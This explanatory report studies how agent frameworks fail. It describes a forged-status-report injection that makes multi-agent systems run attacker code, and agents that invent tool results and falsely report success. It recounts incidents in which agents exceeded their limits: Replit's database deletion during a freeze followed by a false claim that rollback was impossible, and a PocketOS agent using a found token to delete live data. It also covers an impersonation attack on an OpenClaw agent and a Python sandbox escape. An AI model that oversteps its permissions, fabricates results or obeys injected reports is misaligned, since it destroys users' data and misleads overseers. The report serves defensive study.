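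Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a web page or local file containing an attacker's material could get a system to run the attacker's code when a user asked the system to open it. They tested three frameworks that coordinate several agents: CrewAI, Microsoft's AutoGen and MetaGPT. They kept the default settings wherever they could and ran each variant ten times. They used four models from OpenAI and Google, though only the two OpenAI models worked with CrewAI.

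Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Against CrewAI, the web page succeeded in 53% of runs and a local file in 58%. Prompt injections from earlier research, tested for comparison, succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs.

Triedman and colleagues' attack imitated the status and error reports that agents exchange to coordinate their work, whereas earlier injections tried to give a model orders. The agent that opened the file passed the false report to the coordinating agent, which accepted it as that agent's own account of what had happened. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of somebody who has none.

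A model can therefore resist familiar attacks and still be unsafe inside a framework. On CrewAI, GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the attack through the web page succeeded in 62% of runs. In several CrewAI experiments, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it. It then reported success to the coordinator without mentioning the danger, and the coordinator told it to run the code.

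These numbers are limited evidence about agents today. The models date from 2024, and their results varied widely. On MetaGPT, the web page attack succeeded in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One AutoGen configuration has a published average of 58%, which is inconsistent with its four models' scores of between 60% and 100%. CrewAI's average matches the results for its two models. CrewAI no longer has a built-in tool for running code, so a crew would need a separate one for this attack to end the same way.

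The weakness exists even when an agent doesn't run code. For example, a false report that reaches a payments officer could redirect a transfer, unless a rule outside the model limits which accounts can receive money.

### When the tool never ran

An agent can also report a payment that it never requested. CrewAI users described this problem in GitHub issue 3154, whose title includes the complaint that the agent "only simulates tool usage with fabricated output".

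The failure comes from the way a framework reads the model's text. In *LLMs not using function calling?*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, a user who had traced the calls observed that CrewAI described the tools in the prompt and then searched the model's reply for a request. With that method, a run can go wrong as follows:

1. The model writes a tool request and should stop there, so that CrewAI can run the tool.
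2. It continues instead, writing an invented result and then a final answer based on it.
3. CrewAI's parser, the code that reads the reply, finds the final answer and ends the task without reaching the code that runs tools.

It is unsurprising that the model makes up a result in step 2, because results normally follow tool requests. A framework can prevent this by telling the model provider to end the reply at a chosen phrase, provided the phrase appears where expected. Otherwise, the parser has to detect any result in the reply that the framework didn't supply.

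In the invoice example, the model might write a request to pay 1,840 euros, a confirmation with a convincing reference number, and a polite message that the payment has gone through, but the bank would never receive the request. No tool would have run, so neither CrewAI's policy for failed tools nor a hook attached to tool calls would be triggered. The missed payment might go unnoticed until Northgate sends a reminder.

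Several users found evidence in logs outside the agent's own trace that it had reported tool calls it never made. In the forum thread *Tools not being called*, a user reported that an agent claimed to have sent an email and produced a record with its details, but the mail tool's server had received only requests to list the available tools. theorydelta's *CrewAI closed tool fabrication, broken delegation, and SQL injection as not-planned* (2026), a third-party field guide, cites users who monitored their agents with the tracing software Phoenix and found no tool calls in runs where the agents had reported making them.

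The guide also describes its own test of CrewAI 1.14.4 in May 2026, in which the crew's output referred to a tool that had never run. But CrewAI had also passed the model an empty list of tools, which is a different fault from the one in the parser. The test shows that a crew could finish with an invented result, but it doesn't isolate the cause, and it predates the later releases.

### The proposed fixes

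CrewAI contributor qizwiz (2025) proposed checking whether a tool had run by watching for changed files and new processes. This could miss a ledger lookup, which may leave no file behind. The method also monitored the wrong part of the program, because the parser ended the task before CrewAI reached the code for running tools.

A later proposal added nine lines to the parser to make it reject any reply containing both a tool request and a final answer. The parser can apply this rule without checking whether the result is true, because the tool has not run when the model writes the request, so a final answer in the same reply cannot be based on its result. According to theorydelta, CrewAI closed the issue as "not planned" on 19 April 2026, with two proposed fixes still unmerged.

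Gurram's experiments suggest how much such a rule could achieve. They used a simple agent loop, not CrewAI, but its parser also gave priority to the final answer. Among the runs with commercial models in which one detail was to be altered, 469 contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same reply. A parser that rejected this combination would have caught nearly all of the 469 runs, but it would miss a reply that contains no action and falsely states that the payment was made.

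Invented results can also be hard to spot from the answers alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the baseline runs that Gurram could verify. A crude scoring method based on matching words from the reference text marked 63.4% of the model's answers correct. When Gurram checked the tool calls and the values they returned, the figure fell to 5.6%.

### How common the problem is

Model choice makes a large difference. In *Azure's o3 and o3-mini fail to call CrewAI tool*, a forum user reported that OpenAI's o3 called a file-reading tool in perhaps one run out of ten. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 called it correctly every time in more than 30 runs, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in fewer runs. Some of the failed o3 runs produced invented output, while others returned nothing or reported having no access to the files. The user suspected that CrewAI's way of prompting o3 was the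 cause, because the model seemed to work outside the framework, but had no reliable data on that.

This is good evidence that CrewAI agents don't generally invent their tool results, but weaker evidence that a particular model never does. A model that skipped the tool once in ten runs would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), and one that skipped it once in a hundred would usually complete all 30. A company that used the second model to pay hundreds of invoices a month could expect it to skip the tool a few times each month.

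Gurram found a similar spread across 13 models. The share of runs in which an agent reported a result without running a tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These are low estimates, because the automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that two judging models identified. The rates were measured in Gurram's loop and cannot be applied to CrewAI, and none of the user reports provides a general rate for CrewAI either.

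How often an agent calls a tool depends on the interface as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs when Gurram's parser had to find the request in ordinary text, and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model returns the request in a separate structured form. A structured request is unambiguous, but the framework still has to act on it. A user of CrewAI 1.9.3 reported in *Bug in tool invocation for native function calling with Anthropic/Claude* that the framework returned requests from Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent's output and did not run the tools. This failure was visible because the user received a block of code instead of a plausible answer.

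Developers who want to know whether a tool ran may have to record it themselves. When a user asked about this in *Validating a task actually called a tool*, someone replied with a homemade function that writes each of the agent's steps to a file. theorydelta recommends putting the log inside the tool, so that an entry can appear only if the tool has started. In the invoice example, a developer could use this log to catch an invented payment, but a real lookup that returned last year's account number would still produce a normal entry.

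## What happens when actions run without a check?

A false tool result stays in the agent's history, where the agent can later act on it. If the agent only gives an answer, a person can still read it and disagree. But if it pays an invoice or deletes a file, it has usually changed an outside system before anyone reads its report.

Whether anyone can undo a change depends mostly on the system that receives the request. Until April 2026, customers of the hosting company Railway who deleted a storage volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. If a program sent the request, Railway deleted the volume at once, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of an incident that month. Agents tend to send requests the way programs do, so they can bypass safeguards built for people.

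An agent also acts with whatever permissions it has obtained, usually from its user or developer. In the invoice example, the bank checks that a payment request carries valid credentials, but it can't tell whether the bookkeeper typed the amount or a model misread it.

### Wrong, out of scope or without limit

An unchecked action can go wrong in different ways, and the invoice agent could manage all of them:

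- **A wrong action.** The agent carries out the task but gets a detail wrong, such as paying 18,400 euros instead of 1,840.
- **An action outside the task.** The agent finds that the invoice and the ledger show different accounts, and edits the ledger to match. The bookkeeper asked only for a payment.
- **An action without limit.** The bank's confirmation doesn't arrive, so the agent sends the payment again, and keeps sending it.

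A cap on payment size would block the 18,400-euro payment, but it would still allow the ledger edit and any number of 1,840-euro payments.

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted his live files after he asked it to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test environment, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The deletion took less than two minutes and also destroyed the stored version history. The cleanup was part of the job, so a rule against unrequested deletions might not have caught the error. The account rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

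### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. Around 18 July, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

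SaaStr traces the deletion to the application's use of one database for both development and live data. The agent could write to this database, and Lemkin had assumed that development and live data were separate. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. An empty result is not an error, so the model had to interpret it, and no code checked the model's decision before it affected the data.

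The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds, as he recounted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database because all earlier versions were gone. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, so the lasting damage was small. But he had come close to giving up on data that still existed because he believed the agent.

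Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). Some often-repeated details of the case are less certain. The explanation that the agent "panicked" comes from its own reply when Lemkin questioned it. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account, which may not match the actual cause. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent created 4,000 fake users to hide the deletion. The Register, which the paper cites, lists a database of 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors but does not connect it with the deletion.

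Within days, Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes the application, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. A user who publishes without reviewing these changes may still lose data.

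### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder published his account in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own. Together they give this sequence:

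1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
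4. It sent Railway one deletion request with that token.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested.

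The two companies disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane writes that they cannot and that the tokens give full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act more than what it can do there, so a token for the PocketOS project could probably still have deleted the volume if it covered the live environment.

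The agent also had safety rules in its prompt. In what Crane calls a confession, it quoted a rule against destructive git (version control) commands and said it had broken it. But the agent deleted the data through a web request to Railway, which the rule's wording does not cover. A sensible reader would extend the rule to databases, but a model may do so in one run and not in the next. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

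The agent did not need a deletion tool either, because it could run commands on the machine and use a stored token. In the invoice example, a CrewAI hook on the payment tool would not catch a payment that the agent sent straight to the bank from a command line, using a key it had found on the disk.

An agent and its access controls can both contribute to such an incident, though people often argue about which one caused it. At PocketOS, the agent sent a request that nobody wanted, and the token allowed it. Ng and colleagues describe a disputed case at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in which engineers reportedly let the Kiro coding agent try to "delete and recreate" an environment before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon attributed the disruption to misconfigured access controls, not to AI.

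### Six agents and twenty researchers

OpenClaw, an open-source framework, is closer to the original AutoGPT than Replit and Cursor, which are commercial products for writing software. It connects a model of the user's choice to tools, persistent memory, a scheduler and messaging services. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account after a successful trial on a test account. The agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a news report in Russian.

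The same month, in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches.

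In one case, an agent named Ash disabled its own email to protect a secret:

1. A researcher who was not Ash's owner gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep this secret.
2. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then told it to delete the email in question.
3. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher insisted, it looked for alternatives and offered a reset of the email account as a "nuclear" option.
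4. The researcher approved. Ash asked for confirmation, and she approved again.
5. Ash deleted its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

Approval is useful only if the system can identify who has the authority to give it. Ash asked for approval before acting, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion. The owner had no say and had to reinstall the email setup by hand.

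Another researcher tried to exploit this weakness by impersonating Ash's owner, Chris. Ash had already refused the researcher's requests for sensitive information and referred him to Chris. The researcher then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name does not change the account's permanent Discord ID. Ash detected that the ID was not its owner's and refused again.

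The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted him as Chris because of his display name and tone. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona, and gave him administrative access. Ash could have checked his ID as easily in the second channel as in the first. It had checked the first time only because its reasoning happened to lead it to do so, much as the invoice agent happened to look up the ledger. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself.

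### What the cases can show about frequency

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which may be enough reason to fix it, but it does not show how often an ordinary user would run into it. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Their participants wanted the agents to fail, and the paper describes only some of the attempts that did not work.

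The setup was also looser than a careful user's would be. The researchers removed OpenClaw's default tool restrictions and let outsiders talk to the agents, against the project's security recommendations. Both cases above involved the same agent, running Kimi K2.5, so they are poor evidence of how an agent running Claude would have behaved.

Published accidents have a different bias, because people post about a deleted database but not about the thousands of runs in which nothing happened. Ng and colleagues collected 52 safety incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from that count without knowing the total number of runs.

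### Flaws in the frameworks' own tools

In the incidents so far, the damage began with a model's choice of action. The code meant to limit what an action can do can also have flaws, and both AutoGPT and CrewAI had serious ones in 2026.

The AutoGPT Platform included a development block that could write Python code to the server and run it. AutoGPT had marked the block as disabled, but CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-24780* records that in versions before 0.6.44, the code that executed single blocks did not check whether a block was disabled. Anyone with an account could run the block by giving its ID. On a self-hosted installation that allowed sign-ups, an attacker could register for an account.

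After that fix, users could no longer run the disabled block directly, but they could still run it inside a workflow, because the code that validated workflows did not enforce the mark. *CVE-2026-26020 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists version 0.6.48 as the fix and includes GitHub's severity rating of 9.4 out of 10.

Exploiting either AutoGPT flaw required a malicious logged-in user, so the flaws were closer to ordinary software bugs than to agent failures. They still matter for agents because a block on an action works only if every route to that action enforces it. If a company's payment limit applied to single payments but not to scheduled ones, an agent could exceed the limit by scheduling a payment, even without trying to evade it.

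CrewAI's flaws were more directly connected to what a model does. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes four. Two concerned the Code Interpreter Tool, which ran Python code for the agent. The tool normally used a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. If it could not reach Docker, it switched to a weaker sandbox within Python and kept running code.

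The weaker sandbox blocked a list of modules, but the list omitted ctypes, which lets Python call C functions, and code could use it to break out. If an agent followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote code that used ctypes this way while Docker was down, CrewAI would run the code in the weaker sandbox, and it could escape onto the machine hosting the agent. With Docker running, the same code would have started inside the container.

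CrewAI replied that it had documented the fallback, but acknowledged that a silent switch could leave code less isolated than users expected. As with CrewAI's fail-open hooks, the run continues after a safeguard fails.

The other two flaws came from tools that didn't properly validate their inputs. CrewAI's search tools would fetch web addresses on a company's internal network, and a tool for loading data files would open any file path on the server.

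The notice contains conflicting accounts of whether the flaws are fixed. CERT/CC says, in text first published on 30 March 2026, that no complete patch is available. CrewAI says, in a statement dated 20 May and included in the notice, that current releases fix all four flaws. CrewAI removed the Code Interpreter Tool and added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 other tools, though developers can switch the path checks off. CrewAI's statement is presumably the better guide because it is more recent, but it is the vendor's own account. The notice reports no actual attacks.

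### Why some runs never end

Without a limit or a person to stop it, a run that proceeds without errors can end only if the model concludes that it has reached its goal. An agent can finish a task like "Pay invoice 2291", but "Keep the supplier records in good order" has no end point, because there is always another record to check, and each one may lead to more work.

Shapira and colleagues ran into this problem before anyone attacked their agents. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and later restricted it to unread messages. Answered messages no longer counted as unread, so the agent had a clear point at which to stop.

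In a later experiment, a researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file. Each check would change the file, so Ash could never find it unchanged. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

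The agent had finished its part of the task by then, but the scripts kept running. A cap on the agent's cycles would not have stopped them, because they ran outside the loop. OpenClaw's scheduler creates a similar gap. By default it starts a new turn every 30 minutes, so a limit on each turn doesn't limit the total across turns.

Agents can also keep prompting each other. The researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The idea for the test came from a false alarm in which the owner shut Flux down during what looked like an endless conversation, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

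A cap on cycles also doesn't limit the amount of work within one cycle. NVD's *CVE-2026-33235 Detail* describes a text-template block in AutoGPT Platform versions before 0.6.52 that restricted which parts of Python a template could access but not how much computation it could use, so a single template could tie up the server.

Retry rules cause a more ordinary kind of runaway. Suppose an agent repeats a failed call until it works, and each attempt has an independent chance p of success. The chance that the agent is still trying after n attempts is:

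(1 − p)ⁿ

If an unreliable connection lets half of the calls through, the chance that ten attempts all fail is below 0.1%. If the password has expired, every attempt fails, so an agent that retries until it succeeds never stops. A tool can return the same vague error in both cases, so the agent may not be able to tell them apart.

Even a short loop of retries can do damage when the action is a payment. If the bank moved the money but its confirmation was lost, every retry sends Northgate Paper another 1,840 euros. CrewAI's automatic stop would end the task after five identical calls with the same result, but by then the company could have paid the invoice five times.

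## How do small errors add up over a long task?

In the incidents so far, one wrong action usually caused most of the damage. On a long task, an agent can get almost every step right and still fail more often than it succeeds, because each step is another chance to go wrong. Later steps also build on earlier ones, so the effect of an early mistake can grow. Engineers call this a compounding error.

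### The chance of a perfect run

The simplest model supposes that every step succeeds with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened before, and that one failed step ruins the task. The chance that all n steps succeed is then:

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It would complete the four cycles of the invoice run without a mistake 81% of the time.

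| Success per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98.8% | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the agent company Lyzr, point out that even 99.9% per step leaves an error in about one 100-step run in ten. They want developers to build redundancy around the model instead of relying on a better one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stress that once accuracy is high, a small further gain makes much longer tasks possible. They rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

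H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The task length H at which an agent has a 50% chance of success is about 14 steps with 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps with 99% and 693 steps with 99.9%.

The formula gives the chance that every step is correct, which is not always what a user needs. If an agent pays five separate invoices and each takes four steps, it has a 36% chance of paying all five correctly, but on average it pays about four correctly. The 36% is the chance of success only if a mistake in any of the 20 steps makes the whole task fail, as when the agent reconciles a year's payments and carries each balance into the next month.

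### Adding a check to every step

Suppose the framework checks every step, and the check catches four errors in five and allows one retry. A step can then succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, trigger the check and succeed at the second:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988

Over 20 steps, the chance of success rises from 36% to 79%. Using the same check only at the end of the run would raise it to just 54%. The check would catch four failed runs in five, but the agent would then have to repeat all 20 steps, again with a 36% chance of success.

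These figures assume that the check never rejects a correct step. If it rejected one correct step in 20 and the agent used its second attempt instead, the 79% would fall to about 75%. A false alarm after a successful payment would be worse, because the agent would pay again when it retried.

The calculation also treats the steps and retries as independent, but an agent that misreads a smudged 1 as a 7 may well misread it again. It assumes that every step is needed, although an agent can get an unneeded lookup wrong without doing any harm. The 80% catch rate is also an assumption, and a real verifier may not reach it.

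Most of the remaining errors would also be hard to find. Of the twelve steps in 1,000 that would still fail, ten would have passed the check on the first attempt.

Many developers avoid long unsupervised runs. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test suite for multi-agent systems, cites a survey in which almost half of the applications took fewer than five steps before a person evaluated the work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a four-step run still goes wrong about one time in five, but the person has a chance to catch the error before later steps build on it.

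### When agents repair mistakes and when they repeat them

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice and correct their mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by a more recent one for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The newer agent was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating an action that had not worked.

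The formula is too optimistic when one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps. Each prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

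Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

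To test whether the longer prompt alone caused this decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, which is an effect of length. It dropped further as they added more errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Very large models performed almost perfectly with a long, correct history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

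Agent frameworks make this effect possible by keeping the history in the prompt. If the invoice agent has already paid two suppliers without looking them up in the ledger, both unchecked payments are in its history, and it may be more likely to skip the lookup for the third.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 was about as accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained wrong or correct answers. This may be because its written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Removing the history from the prompt helped models without a thinking mode, but asking them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

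A payment agent can't always ignore its history, because the bank's confirmation may appear only there. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, so a model that correctly adds 12 to a wrong total gets that turn right even though the new total is wrong. A model can therefore avoid self-conditioning without correcting the original mistake.

The test was artificial, and its models date from 2025. Their results varied widely. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words of the dictionary task in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one that simulates online shopping.

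### A constant failure rate per minute

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person would need for the task. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Like a radioactive substance, the agent then has a half-life, T₅₀, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time:

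success rate at length t = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

Ord checked this prediction against METR's data. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and estimates each agent's 50% and 80% "time horizons", which correspond to T₅₀ and T₈₀. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

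A constant error rate fits other models less well. It predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Agents failed more often than predicted on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his suggestion that agents have a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, in which every model's failure rate fell during the task. If the analysis is right, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, yet the new analysis showed much the same pattern for it as for the other agents. He suspected that there was too little data on any single model.

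A falling failure rate would help on long runs, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same figures, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and six hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 38 minutes, more than five times its 80% horizon of about 7 minutes. This ratio is within METR's range, even though the agent never becomes more reliable as it works.

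METR's repeated runs support the idea that tasks are a mixture, with some that an agent reliably completes and others that it reliably fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would end the same way only about 3% of the time.

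The agent often fails at the same task every time, so a second attempt may help less than the retry calculation suggests. Repeatable failures are easier to find in testing, though, if the tests include the kind of invoice that causes them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's success curves cannot establish that failure rates fall within a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated runs of the same task are a better test. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a task should be as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises during the task, the equally hard task is less than twice as long, because the total risk of failure grows faster than the task's length.

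For the median model in METR's newer data, the equivalent task was about 1.6 times as long, which hints at a rising rate. But on tasks where METR had only estimated the human time, the figure was almost 2. Difficulty may also grow faster than human time, which would produce the same pattern even if errors did not compound. Zhao found no model whose results clearly showed a falling rate. The preprint has a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so its conclusions need confirmation.

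The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. A constant failure rate per human minute therefore cannot describe tasks both inside and outside that range.

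Recent models have longer horizons, but the estimates are more uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original set.

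METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work may still be harder than the test tasks. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

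A company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs a success rate well above 80%, and at such rates the estimated horizon depends heavily on how the failure rate is assumed to change during a task. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. With the falling rate that Ord considers typical, the 99% horizon would be about 3 seconds. Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

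### Errors that nobody notices during the run

The calculations so far cover only whether a run fails, not how far an error spreads before somebody finds it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 and Claude models. The agents worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several goals. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory problems, such as forgetting a restriction, accounted for a larger share of the failures.

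A model classified most of these failures. It agreed well with expert labels (kappa = 0.84), but the comparison covered only 40 runs.

In one example, the operating system refuses a shell command because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the refusal and issues further commands that assume the first one worked. The system reports the error, so a framework could stop the run as soon as the command fails, but a policy like CrewAI's default, which records a failed tool call and continues, could let the agent carry on.

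Errors in database queries can be harder to catch. For example, somebody renames columns or adds tables, but the agent keeps writing queries for the old structure. Some of these queries fail with an error message, but others run normally and return wrong results.

The invoice agent could make a similar mistake by building a table of unpaid invoices without excluding the cancelled ones. The query would run without an error. The agent might then use the table to forecast the company's cash needs, decide which suppliers to pay first and write a report for the bookkeeper. It could do all three tasks correctly and still get wrong results from each. A 20-step run with this one mistake would score 95% if it were graded by the share of correct steps.

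Comparing the report with the table would not reveal the error, because the two match. Catching it would require checking the original invoices, or testing the table before the agent used it. Fixing the mistake also takes more work when it is found late, because somebody has to trace everything that came from the table.

Running the task again may not reveal where the error began. Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the same agents tended to interact each time, but the order of their calls varied. A developer therefore needs the trace of the run that failed, including the query that built the table. If the agent has saved the table to long-term memory, the cancelled invoices may reappear in later tasks.

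## What happens when an agent stores its mistakes and learns from them?

A mistake in an agent's short-term history disappears when the run ends, but one saved to long-term memory can affect runs that start weeks later, including other people's runs if they share the memory.

Developers often say that an agent with long-term memory learns from experience. In most such agents, this means that the framework stores more text to draw on for later prompts. The text may hold facts, past solutions, or rules that a model has drawn from earlier runs. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, stay the same from one task to the next. A developer can therefore undo what an agent has learned by deleting text, but has to know which text to delete.

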